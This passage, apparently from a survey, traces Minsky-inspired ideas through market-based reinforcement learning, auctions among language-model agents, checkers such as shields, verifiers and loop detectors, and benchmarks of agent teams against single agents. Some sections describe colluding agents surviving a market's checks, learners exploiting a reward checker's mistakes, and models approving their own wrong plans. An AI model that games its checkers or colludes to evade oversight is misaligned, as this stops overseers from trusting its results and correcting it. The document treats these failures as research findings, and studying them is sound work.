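The bidding policies were small neural networks that produced a range of likely bids, from which the program drew one at random. In the simplest test, four actions gave rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so a truthful primitive would bid its action's reward. The cloned society bid closest to these rewards and chose the best actions, compared with a Vickrey auction without clones, an auction in which winners paid their own bids, and a version that rewarded primitives without charging them.

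A harder test, the Chain, had six states in a row and a reward of 0.8 at the far end. Societies without clones never learned the best policy. In some of them the bids shrank almost to zero, and in another the primitive for moving left, away from the goal, outbid the one for moving right.

Clones did not always prevent a bubble. The program drew bids at random, so two clones rarely bid exactly the same amount. A bubble still formed when the previous winner was paid the highest bid but the new winner was charged only the second-highest. The most successful version used the second-highest bid for both payments, so no money was created. It learned fastest and came closest to the true Q-values.

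One experiment tested transfer to a new task. A simulated agent had to open a red door and then reach a green goal. It could choose among three options trained beforehand: opening the door, going to the green goal and going to a blue one. The experimenters then moved the reward from the green goal to the blue one. The society adapted much faster than a single learner that chose among the same options, and a learner without options never solved the task.

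In *Decentralized reinforcement learning*, an article for general readers, Chang and Kaushik (2020) compare the single learner to a command economy, in which one central objective adjusts everything. During the transfer, more of the single learner's network weights changed than the market's, and by larger amounts. This fits Chang and Kaushik's explanation that the market could change one decision without disturbing the rest, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

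In the last test, the society had to restore handwritten digits that had been rotated and shifted. It bought two transformations, one after the other, from a choice of six, and a ready-made program then tried to recognise the digit. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the society reached a mean return of 0.933.

The tasks were small, and results were averaged over three to five runs. The researchers also supplied every transformation in advance, including the three options and the six ways to move a digit. The society learned better ways to use the skills it had, as in Papert's principle, but not new skills.

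### Changing one decision at a time

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues studied the transfer result more closely in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (2021). They imagine a restaurant where one cook heats tortillas, another adds meat and a third wraps the burritos. If the meat makes customers ill, only the cook who adds it should change anything. They call a learning method modular if, given the record of what happened and the current decision rules, knowing the correction to one decision gives no information about the correction to another.

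Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, fail this test because probabilities must add up to 1. If three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, lowering the first to 0.2 forces the other two to rise by a total of 0.3. Methods that credit several decisions with one combined return also fail. The cloned society passes because each correction depends only on the next step and each action has its own bidding policy. The proof does not cover sequences that contain loops.

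The tests used sequences of two or three decisions, one of which had to change. The society adapted faster than PPO, a policy-gradient method, in all nine cases. The gap was largest when the last of three decisions changed, with the society learning 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO. PPO with a separate network for each action was still slower than the society, so separate networks do not explain the whole advantage.

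When the learners returned to an old task after learning another, the society was more than ten times as efficient as ordinary PPO. But here PPO with separate networks did just as well, so the market's way of assigning credit was probably not what prevented forgetting.

Ordinary Q-learning also passes the test if it keeps a separate table entry for every action. Chang and colleagues note that a neural-network version could pass too if each action had its own network, but they did not include one in the comparison. The benefit may therefore come from separate, one-step corrections, which methods other than a market can also provide.

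In all these systems, one agent at a time buys control of everything. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposes dividing the world into goods that different agents can own and change at the same time. An agent that smelts iron would then need to value only ore and iron, not the entire state of the world. But prices for many related goods are much harder to calculate than the winner of one auction.

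### Auctions without payments

Researchers now use auctions to divide work among language-model agents, which are far larger and more general than Chang's primitives. *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025) auctions the right to send messages and limits how much the agents can spend in each round. *IEMAS* (2026) uses predictions of cost, speed and quality to match customers with language-model services.

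Some systems keep the bidding but drop the payments between agents. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), four sizes of the same language model bid for a task by submitting short plans, as stations in the contract net described what they could do. The system estimates each plan's cost from its length and the model's price, and its value from ratings by all four models and from how unpredictable its wording is, which the researchers treat as a sign of informative content. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins. Losing models that are cheaper than the winner can then use past winning and losing plans to write a better bid.

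On web research, the auction solved 67.3% of tasks, compared with 63.8% for the largest model alone, at a 42% lower average price per million tokens. On coding, it solved 61.1%, compared with 58.4%, at a 25% lower price. Most of the improvement remained without the second round of bids. The largest model was useful even when it did not win, because it helped judge the other plans.

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, auction the separate steps of a problem. Each model estimates its chance of success, and the system deducts a charge for cost:

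bid = pᵃ − β × cost

Here p is the chance of success, β sets how much cost matters, and the exponent a, which is at most 1, reduces the effect of small differences between high chances. With a = 1 and β = 0.1, a model with an 80% chance of success and a cost of 1 bids 0.70. A model with a 75% chance and a cost of 0.2 bids 0.73 and wins.

Language models are often overconfident, so Zhou and colleagues correct their estimates using past results. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, its bid should use something close to 60%. They compared auctions with and without this correction:

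| Test | Best single model | Auction, uncorrected | Auction, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

Without the correction, the auction did worse than a single model on four of the five tests. An overconfident model won work it could not do, and it never went bankrupt because it paid nothing for winning.

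Some of the gains are less certain than they look. AIME has only 30 questions, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, the system also received feedback about which answers were correct, and it scored 70.7 without that feedback. An auction is of little use if one model is best at everything. The clearest gain was on SPIQA, where one model was better at finding the relevant material and the other at reasoning about it.

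### An economy of language-model agents

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) bring back payments and bankruptcy in *Economy of Minds*, which cites Minsky, Holland and Baum. All the agents run on the same unchanging language model and differ only in their instructions, which specify when to act and what to do. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the previous winner. Every agent also pays rent from time to time. The system removes bankrupt agents, makes altered copies of rich ones and rewrites the instructions of failed ones to correct their mistakes.

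An agent's bid never changes. A newcomer bids slightly more than its highest rival, so it wins at least once. Suppose an agent bids 3 for a turn worth 5. It gains 2 each time and grows rich, and the system makes a copy that bids a little more than 3 and takes over its work. Bids rise this way until they approach 5. An agent that bids 6 loses 1 each time and eventually goes bankrupt. The researchers also tried letting the language model choose the bids and tying bids to wealth, as Holland did, but fixed bids worked best. Baum had likewise found that adjustable bids could produce speculative bubbles.

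In a test of financial research, each agent had only one of four tools, while a single agent for comparison had all four. Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the economy one at a time:

| Version | Mean accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with every tool | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Full economy | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| No auctions | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| No copies of successful agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
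| No rewritten versions of failed agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |

Removing the auctions lowered the mean by 4.5 points, but removing either way of creating new agents lowered it by at least 19. Most of the benefit seems to have come from replacing and improving agents, not from trading for control. Baum's system also relied on adding new agents and removing bankrupt ones, while Chang's society had a fixed set of agents.

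In mathematics, the economy did worse on average than a single agent. Its agents, which could write only short passages, started at 15.9% and reached a mean of 43.9% after training, compared with 51.9% for one agent without that limit. Their best run reached 57.0%. The economy did better than a single agent in designing computer hardware, where a measure combining energy use and delay fell to 39.3, compared with 43.1 for the single agent.

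A market might also end up with one dominant agent. Qi and colleagues tested this by adding an agent with all four tools to the financial economy. It spread briefly, but soon only one copy was left, while the specialists kept multiplying. The generalist had accumulated broad instructions for many jobs, while the specialists had more precise rules for a few.

Collusion is harder to prevent. Two agents could pay each other 100 for every turn, and neither would become poorer because the payments cancel out. Qi and colleagues show that bankruptcy eliminates a colluding group only if every part of it that might survive loses money in its dealings with the rest of the economy. A group that breaks even can survive and may become a monopoly.

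## How some agents watch and restrain others

A market removes a bad agent only after it has lost money, and a reinforcement learner lowers the Q-value of a bad action only after trying it. Neither would prevent a robot's first fall down a staircase. Minsky thought minds contain agents whose only job is to stop other agents, and that these might hold a large part of what a person knows.

### Knowing what not to do

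Minsky (*Negative Expertise*, 1994) used the term "negative expertise" for knowledge of what not to do. The expert systems of the time, which stored a specialist's knowledge as rules, almost always specified what to do when some condition held. Minsky argued that an expert also needs rules against actions such as walking towards a nearby precipice. People who decide to leave a room do not think of jumping out of the window. A program that listed every exit and tested each one would waste time rejecting the window.

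Negative expertise is hard to study because it never appears in behaviour, and interviews don't reveal it because experts cannot report ideas that never occurred to them. Minsky still suggested that people may accumulate more counterexamples than examples. This conjecture lacks evidence and is difficult to test for the same reasons.

### Suppressors and censors

Minsky described two kinds of agent that restrain others, suppressors and censors. In section *27.2 SUPPRESSORS*, a suppressor recognises the state of mind that came just before an earlier mistake and blocks the action that followed last time. A censor recognises still earlier states and diverts the train of thought before the bad idea forms.

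*The Emotion Machine* illustrates suppressors and censors with the example of a child and a flame (section 3.5, "Correctors, Suppressors, and Censors"). A suppressor blocks the movement when the child considers touching the flame, while a censor keeps the idea from coming up at all. The book also describes a corrector, which reacts once the hand is moving and may be too late.

A suppressor delays the child, who can do nothing until another idea comes. A censor avoids that delay but needs much more memory, since many different states can lead to the same mistake. If each state of mind can follow from ten others, a censor that acts one step before the mistake has to recognise 10 states, while one that acts six steps before has to recognise a million. Minsky concluded in section *27.3 CENSORS* that nobody could solve a complex problem with censors alone, and that a person also needs a positive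 plan.

Censors have to learn which states to recognise. *JOKES and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (Minsky, 1980) proposes that a short-term memory holds what has just happened, so that when something goes wrong, a long-term memory can store the states that led to the error. Minsky took the idea of mental censors from Freud and extended it from forbidden wishes to faulty reasoning. On his account, a joke leads the listener into a reasoning error and the listener forms a new censor against it, which is why the joke is less funny the second time.

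The greater danger of censors is that they also block good ideas. The earlier a censor acts, the more outcomes it rules out, including harmless ones. A censor that stopped a child from ever approaching a stove would prevent burns, but the child would not learn to cook. Minsky noted that a long-range plan starts as a rough sketch with obvious gaps, and that too many active censors would destroy the plan before anyone could fill the gaps. Some experts, he wrote, know so many ways for a project to fail that they find it hard to explore anything new. He suggested switching most of these critics off while collecting ideas and on again to examine them. The person then pursues one promising idea until a critic detects a lack of progress.

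It is often safer to leave a working skill alone and add agents that intervene when it fails. Minsky argued that removing the connection that caused a mistake could do more harm than good, because other behaviour may depend on that connection.

### The B-brain

A censor deals with particular mistakes, but some failures, such as going round in circles, can occur in any task. In section *6.4 B-BRAINS*, Minsky imagines a brain in two parts, A and B. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world, while the B-brain senses and acts only on activity inside the A-brain. If A keeps repeating itself, B can make it do something else. If A is absorbed in details, B can push it towards a broader view. *Negative Expertise* adds that B might switch to another agency when A has asked "why" more than three times in a row.

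B can do all of this without understanding the task. Suppose a robot's B-brain registers only which agents are active, and the sequence Grasp, Move, Release has occurred five times with no other agent active in between. B can detect the repetition by comparing the latest pattern with earlier ones, even though it has no information about blocks. Minsky compares B to a management consultant who can assess a client's strategy without knowing the details of the client's profession.

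Aimless wandering is harder to detect because no pattern has to recur, and Minsky gives no procedure for detecting it. Under one of his 1994 rules, B makes A review its goal when A is not making progress, but B then needs some measure of progress, which the 1986 version did not require.

B can also raise false alarms. Someone adding up a long column of numbers has to repeat the same steps, and B may interrupt because this looks like a loop. Minsky thought this might be why some people find such work boring. In *6.4 A World of Differences*, a later section from *The Emotion Machine*, he suggested that each level of the brain mainly reacts to changes in the level below. A steady repetition in A would then produce no response in B. That fits how people can tap a foot without noticing, but a loop detector should respond to repetition. To catch loops as well, B would need agents that count repetitions.

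The scheme can have more than two levels, since a C-brain could watch B. Minsky warned that the whole system might become unstable if A and B watched each other too closely.

### Six levels of thinking

In *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky extended the scheme to six levels. A draft chapter, *PART V. LEVELS OF MENTAL ACTIVITIES* (Minsky, 2005), explains them through the example of Joan, who is crossing a street when a car approaches. She decides to run, and later remembers that she has an injured knee.

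| Level | Joan's response |
|---|---|
| Instinctive reactions | Turns her head at a sound |
| Learned reactions | Recognises the oncoming car as a danger |
| Deliberative thinking | Compares crossing with retreating |
| Reflective thinking | Reconsiders how she made that hasty choice |
| Self-reflective thinking | Judges that she was reckless |
| Self-conscious reflection | Wonders what her friends would have thought |

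From the fourth level up, Joan thinks about her own thinking, which is also the B-brain's role. The draft includes the objection that reflecting may just be deliberating about one's deliberations, and Minsky agreed that the boundaries between the levels are unclear. He kept the levels because he thought an incomplete theory should leave room for parts it may need later. That is reasonable for a programmer planning a large system, but it makes the claim that there are six levels hard to test.

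Minsky (2005), in *PART VII. Thinking*, put agents called critics at every level. Each recognises one type of problem and tries to switch on a suitable way of thinking. A person would keep changing course if too many critics were active, and would get stuck if none were. Minsky saw a possible example in a patient described by the neurologist Antonio Damasio. After losing part of his frontal lobes, the man still seemed intelligent, but when asked to sort documents he might spend a whole day reading one of them. Damasio suggested that reduced emotion had impaired the man's decisions. Minsky proposed that the man had lost critics, or their connections, and that this had reduced his emotions, but one case is not enough to show which explanation is right.

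### Critics that read a record of thinking

The architecture that Minsky helped design in 2004 turned the B-brain's rules into a catalogue of reflective critics, each with a trigger and a response. In the catalogue of Singh and colleagues, if a search has grown too large, the system looks for methods that produce fewer alternatives. If the system has tried the same thing several times, the critic treats one of the system's managers as incompetent. If the system cannot choose a strategy, it treats the choice as a new problem.

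A year later, Singh's *EM-ONE* (2005), a doctoral thesis supervised by Minsky, put reflective critics into a working program. EM-ONE implemented the lowest three of its six layers: reactive, deliberative and reflective. It stored common-sense knowledge as short stories about what happens when someone acts, and it recorded which critics had run and their conclusions.

One reflective critic responds when the program predicts that an action will succeed and it fails. The critic searches the stories for one in which the same action required some condition, and checks the record to confirm that the earlier reasoning did not use that story. It then turns the failure into negative expertise by adding a test for the condition to the part of the program that organised the reasoning. For example, if a robot failed to attach a table leg because nobody was holding up the table, it would check for a helper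 before it next planned to attach a leg.

Singh demonstrated the program on a detailed scenario in which two simulated robots build a table together. One robot has only one arm and needs help, but the other at first thinks its partner wants to take the table apart. The thesis shows that reflective critics can be implemented in a working program, but not how much they help in general. Singh wrote the critics by hand and left learning them from experience to future work.

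### Masks and shields in reinforcement learning

Engineers now use several kinds of checker that intervene at different steps. EM-ONE's link to Minsky is documented, but these methods developed separately and only resemble his ideas:

| Method | When it intervenes | Closest idea in Minsky's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Action mask | Before the learner chooses | Censor |
| Shield that corrects choices | Between choosing and acting | Suppressor |
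| Verifier | After a language model writes an answer or a step | Suppressor |
| Loop detector | After several similar actions | B-brain |

An action mask removes forbidden actions from the learner's options. Suppose a robot's policy gives probabilities of 0.5 to speeding up, 0.3 to keeping its speed and 0.2 to slowing down. If the mask forbids speeding up, the program sets that probability to 0 and divides the other two by their sum, which gives 0.6 for keeping its speed and 0.4 for slowing down. The robot then loses no time choosing a forbidden action and rejecting it.

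A shield uses the current state to check whether the system could still obey a safety rule after taking the action that the learner proposes. If it could, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe one.

Suppose the robot is moving towards a staircase at 3 squares per step, with 9 free squares before the edge. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by 1 or leave it unchanged, and it then moves at the new speed. If it speeds up, it moves 4 squares and needs at least another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 to stop:

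| Proposed action | Squares needed to move and then stop | Free squares | Shield's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 4 | 10 | 9 | A safe replacement |
| Keep speed at 3 | 6 | 9 | Keep speed at 3 |
| Slow down to 2 | 3 | 9 | Slow down to 2 |

The shield has to work backwards from the fall to find every state in which a fall is unavoidable. Checking only one step ahead would let the robot speed up, because the robot would still be 5 squares from the edge. Minsky's censors also need to recognise the states that precede a mistake, but they learn to do so from experience, while a shield calculates those states from a model of the environment.

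*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) derives shields automatically from rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot never enters this area". In all its tests, learners with a shield performed at least as well as learners without one, and in most the shield also improved learning, probably because a shielded learner wastes fewer attempts on disasters. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the shield's designers supply information about danger that the other learner has to discover. The paper names the need for this information as the method's main downside, but argues that no system can block unsafe actions without some information about which actions are unsafe.

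*Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating a learner's policy as a black box and overriding it only when it would otherwise be certain to break the rule. If the rule changes, engineers can replace the shield without retraining the policy. Minsky had a similar reason for adding critics to an old skill instead of rewriting it.

A shield can hide what the learner has failed to learn. Suppose the robot proposes speeding up, the shield slows it down, and the learner credits the safe result to speeding up. The learner will then never learn that speeding up is dangerous and will always depend on the shield. If it credits the result to slowing down instead, it avoids this mistake but learns nothing about the blocked action, so a designer can also penalize proposals that the shield rejects.

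### Checking the work of language models

For many tasks, nobody can write the rule that a shield would need, but a verifier can be used instead. This is a model trained to estimate whether an answer is correct. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and used a verifier to choose one. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered without it. Both models are now very old, but the method is still common.

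A verifier usually outputs a single number. A score of 0.2 is enough to reject an answer, but it does not distinguish a slip in arithmetic from a misreading of the question. Each critic in Minsky's theory recognises a particular type of failure and suggests what to do about it. A language model that writes criticism in words comes closer to such a critic, though it is far larger than a Minsky agent.

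Karthik Valmeekam, Matthew Marquez and Subbarao Kambhampati compared a separate checker with self-checking in 2023. They gave GPT-4 100 block-stacking problems and let it revise any plan that the checker rejected:

| Checker | Problems solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| GPT-4 itself | 55 |
| A program that tests every step of the plan | 88 |

When GPT-4 checked its own plans, it approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were wrong. The best checker was the program, which contained only the rules for moving blocks. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the size of the gap between GPT-4 and the program is out of date.

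More recent measurements suggest that models are worse at correcting errors in their own work. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) put identical errors either in a model's own output or in a user's message. The 14 models not trained for long reasoning lost an average of 64.5% of their ability to correct an error when it was in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this loss by 89.3%. The word contains no information about the mistake, so the models could often already fix it and only had to be interrupted, as a B-brain would do. Later that year, Jack Lu and colleagues compared 37 models and found that checking worked especially well when the checker came from a different model family.

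Loop detectors are simpler still. OpenHands, an open-source program for running coding agents, compares an agent's recent steps and treats it as stuck if, for example, it has taken the same action and received the same result four times in a row. Like the B-brain, the detector doesn't need to understand the code. It can also mistake useful repetition for a loop, as in the B-brain example with the column of numbers. An agent waiting for a long test to finish may have good reason to check its status four times.

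### When the checker is wrong

A checker is most useful when its errors differ from those of the agent it checks. Suppose an agent gets 20% of its answers wrong. If a checker misses one error in ten, only 2% of the answers are undetected errors. If the checker was trained on similar data and shares most of the agent's misconceptions, it might miss six in ten, which leaves 12%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies. Using a checker from another developer therefore helps less than it might seem. A program that runs the code or tests the plan is more likely to make different errors from the agent's.

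A learner whose reward comes from the checker would also learn the checker's mistakes. Minsky wanted the B-brain to reinforce A's learning whenever A did something that B considered good, which would include anything B misjudged. Cobbe and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem without any further training. Their results improved as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then got worse, probably because a larger set was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly.

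Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. They used one model as the standard of true quality and trained smaller checkers to imitate it. When a checker picked the best of many answers, true quality followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the checker. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, true quality rises to 2.5 at d = 5 and falls back to 0 at d = 10, while the checker's own score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning against the checker produced a similar rise and fall. Larger checkers, trained on more data, allowed more improvement before the decline. Developers can look for the turning point by testing the learner with a second checker that plays no part in its training.

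A shield is less exposed to this problem because it calculates which actions are safe instead of learning to score them. But its calculation depends on an accurate model of the world. If the staircase is 9 squares away and the shield's model puts it at 10, the shield will let the robot speed up, and the robot will then fall even if it brakes as hard as it can.

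## Teams of language-model agents and when they beat one agent

An agent and its checker make a small team. Since 2023 researchers have built much larger teams of language-model agents, and some have named them after Minsky's Society of Mind. The members are far too large and general to be agents in Minsky's sense, so the results mainly show when dividing work among capable agents helps.

### The name returns in 2023

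Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023) credit the idea behind *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* to Minsky and to a 2015 proposal by co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber that one neural network could learn by questioning another. Their networks question each other in ordinary language, so a new member can join without any change to the rest, whereas Minsky assumed that agents have no language in common.

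In one test, a team of five models answered multiple-choice questions about photographs, such as how many suitcases in a picture have tags. Three of the models could interpret images. A language model called the organiser sent simpler questions to those three over several rounds and summarised the answers. Another language model, the leader, read the summary and chose the final answer. The team scored 67.42%, and the best single model in the comparison scored 60.3%. That single model was not part of the team, so the gain may have come partly from the team using better models. But accuracy rose steadily as the number of image models increased from one to three.

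Zhuge and colleagues called this arrangement a monarchy. They also tried a democracy, in which the members saw one another's answers and voted on them. The democracy did worse, and the researchers suspected this was because the image models understood language poorly. The largest society had 129 members, including 50 critics with different professions, and wrote instructions for an image generator. The researchers thought the resulting pictures looked more artistic, but they did not measure this systematically.

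### Debate against a simple vote

In the same year, Yilun Du and colleagues had several language-model agents debate a question. In a typical debate, each agent answers alone, reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually for two or three rounds. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes Du's work as the first demonstration of debate between large language models, and reports that debate improved mathematical reasoning and factual answers.

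A debate produces many answers, however, so comparing it with a single answer is unfair. A better comparison is a vote among agents that never communicate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 combinations of model and test:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 |
| Vote among five answers | 74.7 |
| Debate among five agents | 71.5 |

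The vote used the debaters' own opening answers. Stopping before the discussion would therefore have been both cheaper and, on average, more accurate.

A debate can lower accuracy because agents talk each other out of right answers as well as wrong ones. Let p be the share of agents that are right, c the share of wrong answers that a round corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that a round changes accuracy by

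c(1 − p) − sp

which is positive only when p is below c/(c + s). If a round corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, this limit is 0.2/0.3, or about 67%. A team that starts at 50% rises to 55%, while one that starts at 80% falls to 76%. The formula assumes that the two rates stay the same however many of an agent's peers are right, which is a simplification.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also collected results from nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat one answer from a single agent, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the agent could sample several answers. Most of those 53 advantages were small enough to be due to chance. Six of the nine studies set out to test teams sceptically, so the figures don't show how often teams help in general.

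In his own experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, debated general-knowledge and science questions for three rounds. They scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% and used about 14,000 tokens, though the difference in scores is within the range of uncertainty. The debaters unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, while five separate answers did so on 2.4%. Agreement after a debate is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between agents that have not communicated.

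Communication should be more useful when each agent has information that the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a choice between four candidates. All five agents saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further facts that favoured the right one. After debating, the team chose correctly only 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. One copy of the same model with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. In only 6% of cases, every agent in the team mentioned both of its extra facts. Larger models may do much better, but the result shows that splitting up information creates the problem of sharing it, which one agent with all the facts does not have.

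Giovannelli and Kent, who name Minsky's theory as an inspiration, accept most of this case against debate. They propose using debate for questions that have no agreed answer, with each agent arguing from a different theory of knowledge. That avoids an unfavourable comparison with voting, but makes it harder to tell whether the debate has improved anything.

### Five structures on six kinds of task

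*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest controlled comparison of teams and single agents on tasks that take many steps, such as searching websites or repairing software. The comparison, extended in April 2026, covers 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five agent structures and six benchmarks. Every configuration had the same prompts and tools and a matched computing budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

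The five structures are a single agent and four kinds of team. In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator divides the task and checks the results. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate as equals. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but the other agents can also message one another. In an *independent* team, the agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

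| Task | Single agent's score (%) | Change with a centralised team | Change with an independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8 | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | −1.2% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2 | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4 | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% in financial analysis means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1. Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change over all the teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

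Records of individual attempts help explain the extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to search one source after another, and its research was narrower and shallower.

The Minecraft task involved making objects from a recipe. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the crafting grid and made the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about the recipe and the inventory.

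Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent scored above about 45%. This figure comes from a statistical model in which the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a score of roughly 45%.

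The threshold is imprecise. The 0.040 has a range of uncertainty from −0.074 to 0.155, which by itself could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above. The study also used only six benchmarks, and when the researchers allowed for the similarity of results within each one, they could report the 0.236 only as a tentative pattern. The effect that remained after this correction was that teams do better on tasks where a single agent does well, which does not show whether adding agents hurts.

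The threshold has some independent support. Its predictions were correct for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the two benchmarks added in 2026, although each configuration there attempted only 20 tasks. The table also contains exceptions. Decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9% on office tasks, and centralised teams did badly at command-line work, even though the single agent scored only 34.4%.

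The study reports that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the record of each attempt, and don't count wrong answers. Teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Independent teams, for example, failed 63% of tasks on average, and single agents failed 53.4%. The growth in errors also did not help predict a team's score once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination. Central checking probably helps, but the factor of 17.2 greatly overstates the difference a user would notice.

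The full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in scores on configurations it was not fitted to (R² = 0.373). A version with only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so measures of how the agents coordinated added very little. The full model is more useful for choosing a structure, since it picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. It was much worse at predicting scores on a new kind of task.

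Larger teams also spend more of their budget on coordination. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average and hybrid teams took 44.3. Kim and colleagues estimated that ten agents would need about 157 turns, although they tested no more than nine. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026), teams of 1 to 32 agents built web applications, and tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight. But total tokens, which the customer pays for, rose with every increase in team size.

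### One agent with the same thinking budget

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect little from teams. They study questions that require several facts in sequence, such as the birthplace of the director of a film that won a certain prize. They do not cite Minsky, but their argument applies to any system that divides reasoning among parts.

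Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the message that one member of a team sends to the next. If the sender writes M using only C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; X) is the amount of information that X gives about Y. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. A message can leave out information about the answer but cannot add any. If two directors have the same name and the message mentions only one of them, the next agent cannot find out that it has the wrong person. The single agent can always do at least as well, because it could write the same message itself and answer from that.

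The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Real models overlook facts in long texts and are misled by irrelevant ones, so a good summary may help a model more than the full text. The argument also doesn't apply if another agent has its own documents or tools, because its messages can then contain new information.

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction with four models and two sets of questions. They limited the total number of *thinking tokens*, the tokens that a model uses for reasoning before it answers. The sequential team in the table passed its work from one agent to the next, so it was the closest equivalent of one agent thinking step by step:

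| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent (%) | Sequential team (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

Teams did better than the single agent only at a limit of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Debate almost matched the single agent at the highest limit, and with one of the Gemini models it often did better on the harder questions. The comparison was not exactly equal, because the Gemini teams made several calls and produced more visible thinking than the single agent under the same limit. That would have favoured the teams, so it strengthens the evidence for the single agent's advantage.

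The two systems made different mistakes. With one Gemini model and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things. This sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent never considered, but the team also drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the team mentioned the correct answer in its reasoning but left it out of the final answer.

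Tran and Kiela also damaged the context to find out when teams catch up. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead. At 50% the gap was smaller, and at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect. But the team never took the lead when they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences on the same topic. Few users would give an agent a text with 70% random tokens, so the experiment is better evidence for the theory than for using teams in practice.

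These comparisons all hold the budget fixed, but a customer may be willing to pay for more computing or may care most about finishing sooner. The largest teams of 2026 worked under those conditions.

### Two proofs that teams completed

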